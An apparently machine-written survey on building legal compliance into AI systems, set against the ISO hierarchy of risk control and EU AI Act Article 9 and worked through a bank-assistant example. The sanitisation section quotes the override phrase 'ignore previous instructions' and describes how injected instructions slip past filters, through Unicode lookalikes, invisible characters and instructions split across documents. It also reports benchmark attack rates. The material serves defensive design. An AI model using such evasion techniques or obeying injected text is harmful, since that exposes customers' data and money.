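# Compliance by design for AI systems: ordering and layering input sanitisation, bounded generation, detection and correction

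## The principle of design first, safeguards second and warnings last

Compliance by design means building legal requirements into a system's architecture instead of only checking afterwards whether the system met them. In generative AI, builders usually attempt this by surrounding one model with software that cleans the input, limits what the model can produce, checks the output and corrects faults. Makers of machines and medical devices follow an older, related rule called the hierarchy of risk control. They must first reduce risk by changing the design, then add protective measures against the remaining risk, and rely on warnings only for what those measures don't remove. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act applies much the same order to high-risk AI systems.

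### Hazard, harm, risk and residual risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes two standards built around this rule, ISO 14971 for medical devices and ISO 12100 for machinery. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the third edition of ISO 14971, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A live electrical contact is a hazard even when nobody is near it, and the shock is the harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a maker can lower it by making accidents rarer or milder. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all measures are in place.

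These definitions fit software imperfectly. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, limits harm to physical injury and damage to health, which excludes an error such as a bank refunding the wrong person. A note adds that the same process can work equally well for damage to property. The introduction to ISO 14971 lists data among the property that a device can damage, which clearly covers a corrupted record but less clearly a leaked one.

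The machinery draft also distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user has added theirs. A warning affects only the second, because it does nothing until the user acts on it. ISO asks for both risks to be reduced to a tolerable level rather than to zero, and that level is usually the point where further feasible measures would bring no significant reduction. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the AI Act's "acceptable residual risk" to a similar test in older safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable".

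### The three steps and the reason for their order

ISO 12100 calls this rule the three-step method. The first step is inherently safe design, in which the designer removes a hazard or reduces its risk without guards or protective devices. If two moving parts could crush a hand, for example, the designer can widen the gap until a hand passes safely or narrow it until no finger fits. The second step is safeguarding, which adds guards, interlocks and sensors. The third is information for use, in which the manufacturer tells users about the remaining risks. Only the first step can eliminate a hazard, and ISO forbids manufacturers to use information as a substitute for the first two steps.

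*Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, an explainer from the British standards body BSI, gives medical examples of design, safeguards and warnings: a single-use device that physically cannot be reused, a cover that protects against electric shock, and a warning against reuse. BSI counts alarms as protective measures, although an alarm also depends on somebody responding to it.

The history of the electrode lead wire illustrates the difference between the steps. These wires run from electrodes on a patient's skin towards a monitor, and many ended in bare metal pins that also fitted power cords and wall sockets. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted 24 infants and children who received large shocks this way between 1985 and 1994, five of whom died. The agency had sent alerts in 1985 and 1993, and had asked for permanent warning labels on apnea monitors, which track an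 infant's breathing. It had also required protected wires on new apnea monitors. In 1993 a 12-day-old baby still died in a hospital whose monitor had come with protected wires, because the hospital was using an unprotected cable and unprotected electrodes from two other manufacturers.

FDA's *Medical Devices; Proposed Performance Standards for Electrode Lead Wires* (1995) concluded that no label could adequately correct the risk. The final rule, *Medical Devices; Establishment of a Performance Standard for Electrode Lead Wires* (1997), required connectors that cannot touch live parts, so protection does not depend on an alarm or an attentive nurse. It applied the requirement to the wires and cables rather than to the monitors, so that swapping a part would no longer undo the safe design. The record up to 1997 is strong evidence that warnings failed, but weaker evidence about the connectors,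 because they became compulsory only afterwards.

ISO's general reason, given in the machinery draft, is that measures inherent to a machine are likely to remain effective, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be defeated" and users may not follow the information they receive. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), an earlier edition, contains almost the same sentence, so the reasoning is settled, although the standard is still being revised. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, lists a further draft dated July 2026.

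ISO tells designers to expect people to defeat a safeguard if it slows production, is hard to use or prevents a task. The counterpart in an AI system is the false refusal, where the system blocks or declines a legitimate request. If a filter produces enough false refusals, somebody will probably loosen it or switch it off.

The order is not absolute. A designer may turn to safeguards when eliminating the hazard is not practicable, and ISO ranks the machine's ability to perform its function directly after its safety. The designer must also check whether each added measure has created a new hazard.

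Workplace safety has a longer version of the same list. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), lists elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment, in that order. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Reducing hazards with the Hierarchy of Controls* traces the list to the National Safety Council in 1950.

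Applying the hierarchy to AI takes some interpretation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) starts from the three steps in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide for writers of safety standards. It then arranges AI measures by whether they act on the training data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider ecosystem. The paper describes this as an attempt to stay close to the principle, but says existing standards offer limited help with such AI-specific measures. The ranking is an analogy with machines, and whether it holds for a given AI system is an empirical question.

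### Where the phrase "compliance by design" comes from

The phrase "compliance by design" has a separate origin in research on business processes, the sequences of tasks by which a firm opens an account or approves a loan. Casanovas, González-Conejero and de Koker (2017), in *Legal Compliance by Design (LCbD) and through Design (LCtD)*, contrast it with compliance by detection, in which a firm checks a process during or after its operation and redesigns it if the check finds a violation. Under compliance by design, the firm takes the rules into account while designing the process. The same system can use both approaches at different stages, and Casanovas and colleagues note that experts usually recommend both.

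They trace one of the first uses of "compliance by design" in computer science to a 2007 paper by Shazia Sadiq, Guido Governatori and a co-author, written when firms were adapting to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on company accounts. They also found an earlier use outside computing, in a 2004 engineering thesis that described roundabouts as securing "speed compliance by design" because drivers have to slow down for the bend whether or not the police are watching.

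Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, implemented the method in a program called Regorous. It generates the possible paths through a process and, at each task, works out which legal obligations are in force. It then determines whether the process has fulfilled each obligation, violated it, or violated it and made up for the violation. A process is fully compliant only if every path is.

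Such a program can only check a process against somebody's reading of the law. Casanovas and colleagues give the example of a statute, written before mobile phones, that requires banks to identify their customers. One bank decides the spirit of the law now calls for a phone number, while another reads the text literally and leaves the number out to save money. Each can build its reading into its software and call the result compliant.

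*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) applies a variant of the idea to generative models. A model drafts the arguments for a safety or legal certificate, and a conventional program admits each draft to the official record only if it satisfies fixed rules, for instance that every claim links to a piece of evidence. The rules guarantee that the link exists, but not that the evidence is good.

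Compliance by design therefore overlaps with the hierarchy of risk control, but the two are not the same. A firm that plans an output checker into its AI system from the start is practising compliance by design. The checker is still a safeguard in the hierarchy, because the model can still produce the fault and the checker has to catch it.

### A bank's assistant and its four controls

Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant built on a large language model. A customer asks about a charge. The assistant searches the bank's documents, composes an answer from what it finds, and can issue a refund of up to £25. Four failures matter most:

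- It gives a false answer, such as a wrong fee or a deadline that does not exist.
- It leaks personal data, for example another customer's address.
- It follows an injected instruction. Prompt injection is text, often hidden in a document or web page, that a model wrongly treats as an instruction.
- It issues a wrongful refund, through its own error or because somebody tricked it.

Four kinds of control can act on these failures. Input sanitisation removes, masks, marks or rejects parts of the input before the model reads it, as when a program blanks out a card number in the customer's message. Bounded generation restricts in advance what the model can output or do, for example by confining it to a fixed set of documents or limiting its permissions. Detection checks an output or a proposed action for faults before it takes effect. Correction responds to a detected fault by blocking, rewriting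 or regenerating the output or action, undoing the action, or passing the case to a person.

Commercial tools already package these controls. *guardscope* (2026) lists several, including NeMo Guardrails, which checks inputs, outputs and the execution of actions, and Presidio, which finds and redacts sensitive data. For correction, *AI Safety* (2026) describes a system that checks a proposed action and can then permit it, impose additional controls, request a revised plan, escalate to a human reviewer or fall back to a safe state. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) reports that industry has converged on layered arrangements like these, in which several controls act on the same request, output or action. It adds that they "rarely guarantee safety" because most rely on rules of thumb and lack proof that they cover every case.

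The hierarchy sorts the bank's options differently, by how each one reduces the risk:

| Failure | Change to the design | Safeguard | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | For questions about fees, show the approved text word for word | Compare each claim with the retrieved documents | A notice that answers may contain errors |
| Leaked personal data | Give the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's records | Scan replies for names and account numbers | Guidance to staff on what to keep out of shared documents |
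| Injected instruction | Deny refund powers to the component that reads outside text | Scan incoming documents for hidden instructions | Advice to staff about suspicious files |
| Wrongful refund | Leave out the refund function | Check each refund against the disputed charge | A request that customers report mistakes |

### Order of priority and order of execution

The order of priority is the order in which a maker should consider measures while designing the system. The order of execution is the order in which controls act on a request while the system runs. The two are easily confused, partly because of the vocabulary. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026), for example, calls input filters "the first line of defense at inference time", meaning while the model is answering. Running first does not make these filters design measures. A filter that scans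 the customer's message for suspicious wording leaves the hazard in place, because the assistant can still issue refunds and obey a planted instruction that the filter misses. Leaving out the refund function ranks at the top of the order of priority but does not appear in the order of execution, because there is nothing to run.

A design measure can also act in the middle of a request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through the example of an assistant, using assumed success rates for each layer. Attempts to retrieve documents that the user has no right to see succeed every time against the combination of the model's own refusals, an input classifier and an output filter. Adding access control on the documents cuts the success rate to 2 per cent. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, adding the input classifier lowers the attack's success rate only from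 80 to 76 per cent, because the classifier does not receive the retrieved text. These figures follow from the assumptions and are not evidence about real systems, but they illustrate why a control can stop only what passes through it, however early it runs.

The order in which controls run has its own reasons, mostly what each control needs from the others. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI operators in simulated control rooms, passes messages through up to ten guardrails in a fixed sequence. It checks where a message came from before classifying it, and classifies it before applying the policy rules. A lock that prevents operators from silencing certain alarms runs after a language-model advisor, so the lock still holds if somebody overrides the advisor's veto.

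The four controls do not correspond one-to-one with the three steps either. Bounded generation comes closest to safe design, but only where the limit holds without anything having to recognise a fault. ISO makes a similar distinction for machines. Restricting the mass or speed of a moving part is a design measure, while a device that stops the part from exceeding a set speed is a protective device. Masking card numbers is likewise a safeguard, because a program must first find the number, whereas a customer record without a card number needs no masking. A limit on the bank's refunds can be either a design measure or a safeguard. If the refund function draws on an account that never holds more than £200, the bank cannot lose more than that between top-ups, whatever the model does. If a program instead compares each refund with a limit, the possible loss depends on that program working correctly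 and staying switched on.

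## What laws and standards require

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act attaches different duties to controls that count as design and those that count as safeguards. It binds the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer, so a bank that builds and uses its own assistant is both.

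### The three duties in Article 9(5)

The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists three requirements for a provider choosing its measures. The provider must (a) eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible", (b) add mitigation and control measures, "where appropriate", for risks that it cannot eliminate, and (c) give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

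The AI Act lists the steps of ISO's three-step method but never states an order, only that "the following shall be ensured". The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation contains almost the same three points, but manufacturers must follow them "in the following order of priority".

Any argument for a strict order therefore has to rest on the points themselves. Point (b) covers only "risks that cannot be eliminated", so a provider must work out which risks it can eliminate through design before it relies on a safeguard. Point (a) also lacks the qualification "where appropriate". *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* reads the article as a hierarchy, in which controls and warnings address the risks that the provider cannot design out. But point (c) is not a last resort, because the provider must supply the information however safe the design is. The most natural reading is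 a cumulative list in which design comes before mitigation and information accompanies both.

Article 9(5) does not require several layers. If one design change removes a hazard, point (b) requires no further measures for it. If the hazard remains, a single adequate safeguard can be enough, provided the residual risk is acceptable. Providers have no express duty to put a second filter behind the first, or to measure how often both miss the same case. Paragraph 4 comes closest to such a duty, but it covers interactions between legal requirements rather than between filters. Providers must consider how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, record-keeping and cybersecurity, interact when they apply together. A provider should therefore notice, for example, if masking personal data leaves it unable to test for bias.

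Other articles add some layering. Article 14 requires providers to design their systems for human oversight, aimed especially at risks that persist despite the other requirements. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* calls this "a layered safety net", although whether people catch the errors is an empirical question. Article 15 mentions technical redundancy, such as backup plans, but only as one way a provider may make its system robust.

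Paragraph 3 limits all these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, the article does not cover a risk that the provider cannot reasonably reduce in these ways, so the test of acceptability does not apply to it. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues more strictly that the provider should not deploy the system if even state-of-the-art measures leave an unacceptable risk. That view fits the Act's purpose better, but paragraph 3 makes it harder to derive from the wording.

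### How much residual risk is acceptable

The Commission's 2021 proposal was stricter, requiring providers to identify all "known and foreseeable" risks and reduce them through design "as far as possible". The final text narrows "foreseeable" to "reasonably foreseeable" and replaces "possible" with "technically feasible". The European Parliament also wanted an explicit reasonableness test for residual risk, but the final text omits it.

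Some legal scholars conclude that the EU has abandoned the older and stricter rule. But the new phrase doesn't mention cost either, so most of the dispute is now about the word "acceptable". Suppose, for example, that a further check on the bank's assistant would cost £30,000 a year and prevent £20,000 of harm to customers.

- If the bank must reduce risk as far as possible, it has to install the check.
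- If it must reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, it can stop only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £30,000 to prevent £20,000 of harm is probably not gross disproportion, so it probably still has to install the check.
- Under an ordinary cost–benefit test, it can leave the check out.

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* favours the standard of reasonable practicability. Defenders of the cost–benefit test object that any stricter test makes providers spend more than the harm is worth, which would conflict with the Act's stated aim of supporting innovation. The Act does not specify which of the two tests applies.

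Scholars also disagree about whether a system's benefits count in deciding if its residual risk is "acceptable" under the AI Act. It seems odd to treat a diagnostic tool and a program for calculating staff bonuses alike just because they carry the same residual risk, and European medical device law does weigh a device's risks against its benefits. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that the AI Act leaves no room for such weighing, since it regulates risks and contains little about benefits. Other scholars think "acceptable" is broad enough to include it.

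Neither approach works well for fundamental rights, because there is no agreed price for a disclosed address or a discriminatory answer. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for such harms, and suggests that bias amounting to systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable. It also predicts that the limit will tighten over time, since a bias that may be acceptable today because nobody knows how to remove it may become unacceptable once a remedy is standard practice.

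Before putting a system on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The provider sets these itself, but the thresholds must suit the system's purpose.

### Where the bank's four controls fit

If Article 9 applies to the bank's assistant, it does not cover all four of the assistant's failures equally, because it concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A leaked address clearly affects the customer's right to data protection. A wrongful refund of £25 mostly costs the bank, and the article does not protect against the bank's own losses. A false answer about a fee falls between these two cases. An injected instruction matters because of what it causes, such as a leak.

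The four controls fit points (a) and (b) no more neatly than they fit ISO's three steps:

| Control | Case for design, point (a) | Case for mitigation, point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Input sanitisation | The bank strips card numbers from its documents before the assistant can search them | A program has to recognise and mask a card number in each message |
| Bounded generation | The assistant has no permission to open other customers' records | A program compares each refund with a limit |
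| Detection | The output filter is part of the system that the provider designed | The model still produces the fault and the filter has to catch it |
| Correction | The provider built in a fallback to approved text | The fallback works only after a check has found the fault |

Point (c) covers what the bank's staff receive: the instructions for use, known limitations and any training.

The output filter is the hardest control to classify. Point (a) refers to the design of the system rather than of the model, and a filter that the provider builds in is part of the system. But almost every technical control would then count as design, and point (b) would cover very little. Under ISO's approach, the filter is mitigation because the hazard remains. The second reading is more convincing, partly because EU law generally favours interpretations that give each provision some effect.

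If the filter counts as design, the bank can offer it as proof that it has met point (a) and keep the access that makes the leak possible. The bank has to explain why it could not eliminate the risk if the filter counts as mitigation. Removing the assistant's access to account records is technically easy, but the bank would answer that looking up charges is part of the assistant's intended purpose and that the assistant would be a different product without it. Since the provider defines the intended purpose, it has considerable influence over what design can "feasibly" eliminate. A regulator could still reply that access to one customer's records at a time serves the same purpose with less risk.

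### When the duties apply, and to which systems

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the previous date for Annex III uses as 2 August 2026, and papers written before the change often use that date. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are that the supporting standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

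The amendment also affects who will have to comply. A system on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This could work against the hierarchy of risk control, because a provider that redesigns an old system to remove a hazard may have to meet all the new requirements, while one that only adds a warning probably will not.

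Machinery, where the three-step method has long been the rule, is no longer directly subject to Article 9. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the European Parliament and Council allow the Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Article 9, where product law already gives equal or better protection.

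Most generative systems fall outside Article 9 because the Act classifies systems mainly by their use, and running on a large language model does not make an assistant high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the European leasing industry's federation, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The bank's assistant would probably be high-risk too if it began assessing loan applicants. As long as it only explains charges and issues small refunds, the Act's main requirement is that customers be told they are dealing with a machine. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that this requirement still applies from August 2026.

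The bank must also follow data protection law, whatever the system's risk category under the AI Act. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to build data protection into their processing from the planning stage, and to process by default only the personal data they need for each purpose. This design duty applies more directly to a leaked address than Article 9 of the AI Act does.

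One new rule requires safeguards in generative systems. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited certain systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system is not intended to generate such material but can foreseeably and reproducibly do so, the provider may sell it only with reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material and correct misuse that people observe or report.

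Prevention and correction are therefore both compulsory here, so this rule comes closer to requiring layers than Article 9(5) does. The European Parliament and Council list examples without ranking them, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. They also state that the prohibition should not prevent providers from developing the underlying technical capability. A provider may thus leave the hazard in place and guard against it, even where a designer following ISO would first ask whether the capability could be removed.

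### The draft standard on risk management

European standards are supposed to turn these general duties into procedures. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write most product standards, to draft them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

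CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, May 2026) is the draft standard that corresponds to Article 9. Clause 9.1 is titled "Hierarchy of risk control", a phrase that Article 9 does not use. The following clauses cover verifying the measures, evaluating the residual risk, checking that risk control is complete and evaluating the overall residual risk. This sequence resembles the one in ISO 14971, from which the draft also borrows some definitions. If the final standard keeps this structure, providers that follow it will work with an explicit hierarchy even though the Act has none.

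The CEN and CENELEC draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable levels, which leaves the dispute about them open. It defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research, so a provider would not have to adopt every promising new filter. A note adds that foreseeable misuse can be intentional, which helps bring deliberate attempts to trick the bank's assistant within the provider's analysis.

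The standard is not yet final. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 September to 11 November 2026 as the period for public comments in Germany. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft that passes this enquiry stage can skip the usual formal vote, with comments deferred to the next version. This saves time, but the first edition could appear with known objections unresolved. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are developed.

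The standard will have its full legal effect only once its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has the reference published. From then on, authorities presume that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026) reported in October that EN 18286, a standard on quality management, had become the first to reach this stage. prEN 18228 contains no figure for how many leaks are acceptable, so gaining this status would not give the bank one.

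### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that assistants like the bank's run on. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026 and instead points providers to its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary. Providers can use it to demonstrate compliance, but the European Parliament and Council confirm that it carries no presumption of conformity.

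The code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Signatories analyse large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. They then adopt appropriate safety measures. The code's examples include filtering the training data, monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing the model in stages. The measures must also withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

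Like the new rule on intimate images, the code does not rank its examples. A signatory could rely on one or combine several, depending on what reduces the risk to the level it has set. The code is more specific about who is responsible for the result. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also give the people assigned these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

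The bank gains little from this directly. Its supplier may have excellent filters against questions about pathogens, but these do not affect whether the assistant quotes the right fee or refunds the right customer.

### Chinese and American counterparts

China's rules are far more specific. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in 2024 to support the government's interim rules on generative AI. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed a year later. The 2024 document includes controls at several points. Providers must assess each source of training data, check what users type in every conversation, and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful content. It also sets numerical thresholds:

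| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data | None stated | Reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful |
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, reviewed by software | 10% of all items | At least 98% acceptable |
| Generated answers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
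| Questions the model should refuse | 300 test questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 test questions | At most 5% refused |

The last threshold is unusual because it limits false refusals, so a provider cannot pass by blocking everything doubtful. Article 9 contains no comparable figure.

TC260's thresholds are easier to verify than "acceptable" risk, but not necessarily stricter. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass. The test questions also come from fixed banks, so the results are a poor measure of how well a service resists an attacker who keeps rewording a request. The purpose also differs from Europe's. TC260's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", a category that includes political speech, and also covers discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of personal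 rights and unreliable answers.

The United States has mostly relied on voluntary guidance, as *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* observes. The main document for this subject is the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a companion to its general AI Risk Management Framework. Three of the 12 risks it describes apply closely to the bank: confabulation (false content that a model presents confidently), data privacy, and information security, which covers prompt injection.

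The profile suggests more than 200 actions, grouped under the framework's four functions: governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. They include testing before release, reviewing sources and citations in a model's output, and planning for incidents. The actions are grouped by the type of work involved rather than by how strong they are, so design has no formal priority over filters or warnings. Under the general framework, an organisation can respond to a high-priority risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Avoiding a risk, for example by leaving out the refund function, can be equivalent to eliminating it by design. Article 9(5) has no equivalent to transferring a risk, for example by buying insurance, because insurance would compensate the bank without making the assistant less likely to leak a customer's address.

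## Cleaning the input and limiting what the model can produce

Unlike most input sanitisation, the strictest forms of bounded generation don't rely on a program to recognise a fault, but they remove options that honest customers sometimes need.

### Input sanitisation, step by step

FINOS's *Model Input Filtering and Sanitisation*, a control text from a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires a bank to validate users' messages, retrieved documents and tool results before the model reads them. If the check finds an injection or sensitive data, the bank must block or sanitise the input. Builders combine several techniques to do this, usually starting with normalisation.

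**Normalisation** converts different encodings of the same text into one form. An attacker can write "ignore" in full-width letters, put invisible characters between the letters or swap one letter for a Cyrillic lookalike, and a rule that searches for the plain word will miss all three. Standard Unicode normalisation handles the full-width letters. The builder has to strip the invisible characters separately and replace the lookalikes using another table, and replacing them can damage Russian text. Normalisation doesn't change an attack written in ordinary letters.

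**Masking** replaces personal data with a placeholder. *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a guardrail on what users type. Card numbers are fairly easy to find because they have a known length and a check digit. Names are harder because "Harris" may be a customer or a shop, and the assistant can't look up a charge if the program has masked the shop's name. A phrase such as "the dentist on Mill Lane with twins" can identify somebody without naming them.

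**Pattern rules** search for known wording, such as "ignore previous instructions". They are fast and predictable, but they catch only the wording on their list. *CT0* (2026) tested such rules on tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which a model handles simulated email, banking, Slack and travel bookings while attackers plant instructions in the data. The rules stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent (a model that calls tools) completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 when it had no guard. One likely reason is that blocking a poisoned document also withholds the legitimate information in it. The test used only two fixed attacks, so it doesn't show whether the rules would stop reworded ones.

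**Learned classifiers** are models trained on examples of attacks. They give each text a score, and the builder chooses the score at which to block it. They can recognise some rewordings that no rule lists, but they also miss some attacks and block some harmless text. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that its injection classifier caught 95.8 per cent of attacks with no false alarms in a test of 30 inputs. Those figures imply that it caught 23 of 24 attacks and that only six inputs were harmless. Six is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

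Some classifiers interfere with ordinary tasks much more than others. One learned guard in *CT0* cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut completed tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. Another guard from the same project allowed 2 attacks, with 22 tasks still completed.

A filter can also rewrite a document instead of blocking it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes DataFilter, a model that receives the user's request and the untrusted text and removes the hostile instructions. Having the request helps, because "pay £25 to this account" is normal in an invoice but suspicious in a restaurant review.

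**Marking the source**, also called spotlighting, labels or encodes untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. It doesn't depend on recognising attacks, because the program already tracks where each text came from. But nothing forces the model to respect the label. In one local set-up that *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) tested, nearly every attack succeeded despite spotlighting. The agent in that set-up was already poor, completing only 9 of 120 ordinary tasks securely with or without the labels.

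Each of these techniques also acts only on the text that passes through it. A filter on the customer's message cannot catch an instruction hidden in a document that the assistant retrieves afterwards, which is why Lu and colleagues list separate guardrails for users' messages, retrieved data and tools.

Even a filter in the right place can miss problems. An attacker can split an instruction across two documents that each look innocent, and a document can state the wrong fee without any suspicious wording. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that input defences generally rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee of security.

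### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one. Constrained decoding changes these probabilities before the program picks:

1. A grammar, which is a formal description of the permitted outputs, yields the set of tokens that may come next.
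2. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It divides each remaining probability by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the output is complete.

An allowed token with probability P therefore ends up with probability P/Z. Suppose the bank's refund program accepts only "approve" or "refuse", and the model's vocabulary has four tokens:

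| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the grammar | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| approve | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67 |
| refuse | 0.15 | Yes | 0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33 |
| perhaps | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The refund program now always receives a word it can act on. But if the customer is owed nothing, the right answer is "refuse", and the model is still twice as likely to produce "approve". Constrained decoding guarantees the form of an answer but not its truth. A grammar can ensure that a refund is a number between 0 and 25, but it cannot check whether the bank overcharged the customer.

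*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely if the grammar permits that answer and the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Masking divides each of these by the total probability of the tokens the grammar permits at that step, which is at most 1, so the product can only stay the same or rise.

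This result is weaker than it sounds, because it compares masking with a single unconstrained attempt and counts every malformed answer as wrong. Masking can make a wrong answer much more likely. Suppose the grammar permits only "refund £12" and "none". The model begins with "refund" 90 per cent of the time and "none" 10 per cent of the time. Without masking, it would follow "refund" with "refused" 90 per cent of the time and "£12" 10 per cent of the time.

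Without the grammar, the model would write "refund £12" only 9 per cent of the time. The grammar forbids "refused", so every output that begins with "refund" becomes a payment, and the bank pays 90 per cent of the time. The probability of "none" is still 10 per cent, as the proof requires. If the bank instead discarded malformed outputs and retried until it got a valid one, it would get "none" 53 per cent of the time (0.10/0.19). The remedy is to permit a wording for every decision the model might reach, in this case by allowing "refund refused".

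### What constrained decoding does to answer quality

Earlier studies found that models reason worse when they have to answer in a rigid format, and many people blamed the masking. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the request for a format from its enforcement:

| Condition | Outputs in the right format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer | Not applicable | 61.5% |
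| Prompt asks for a format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Prompt asks for a format and a grammar enforces it | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from asking the model for the format. Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. When the prompt and the expected format stayed the same, masking either left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

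The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4 per cent, came from grammars that contained some knowledge of the task. For example, one task was to join the last letters of four names, and the grammar accepted only four-letter answers. Constraining the reasoning was less reliable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 per cent.

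The size and type of model matter too. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) notes that Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in most closed-weight models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) gives a stronger warning about models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, describing the danger as "wrong answer, valid schema". A malformed answer causes an error that somebody can notice, but the bank's refund program would carry out a well-formed wrong answer. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) therefore scores form and content separately.

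Masking can also be slow. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) measured response times 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with masking on a school mathematics test with small models, although the slowdown depends on the software. A sensible compromise is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final record. Nguyen and colleagues found that switching this way added fewer than 15 tokens.

### Approved sources and code written in advance

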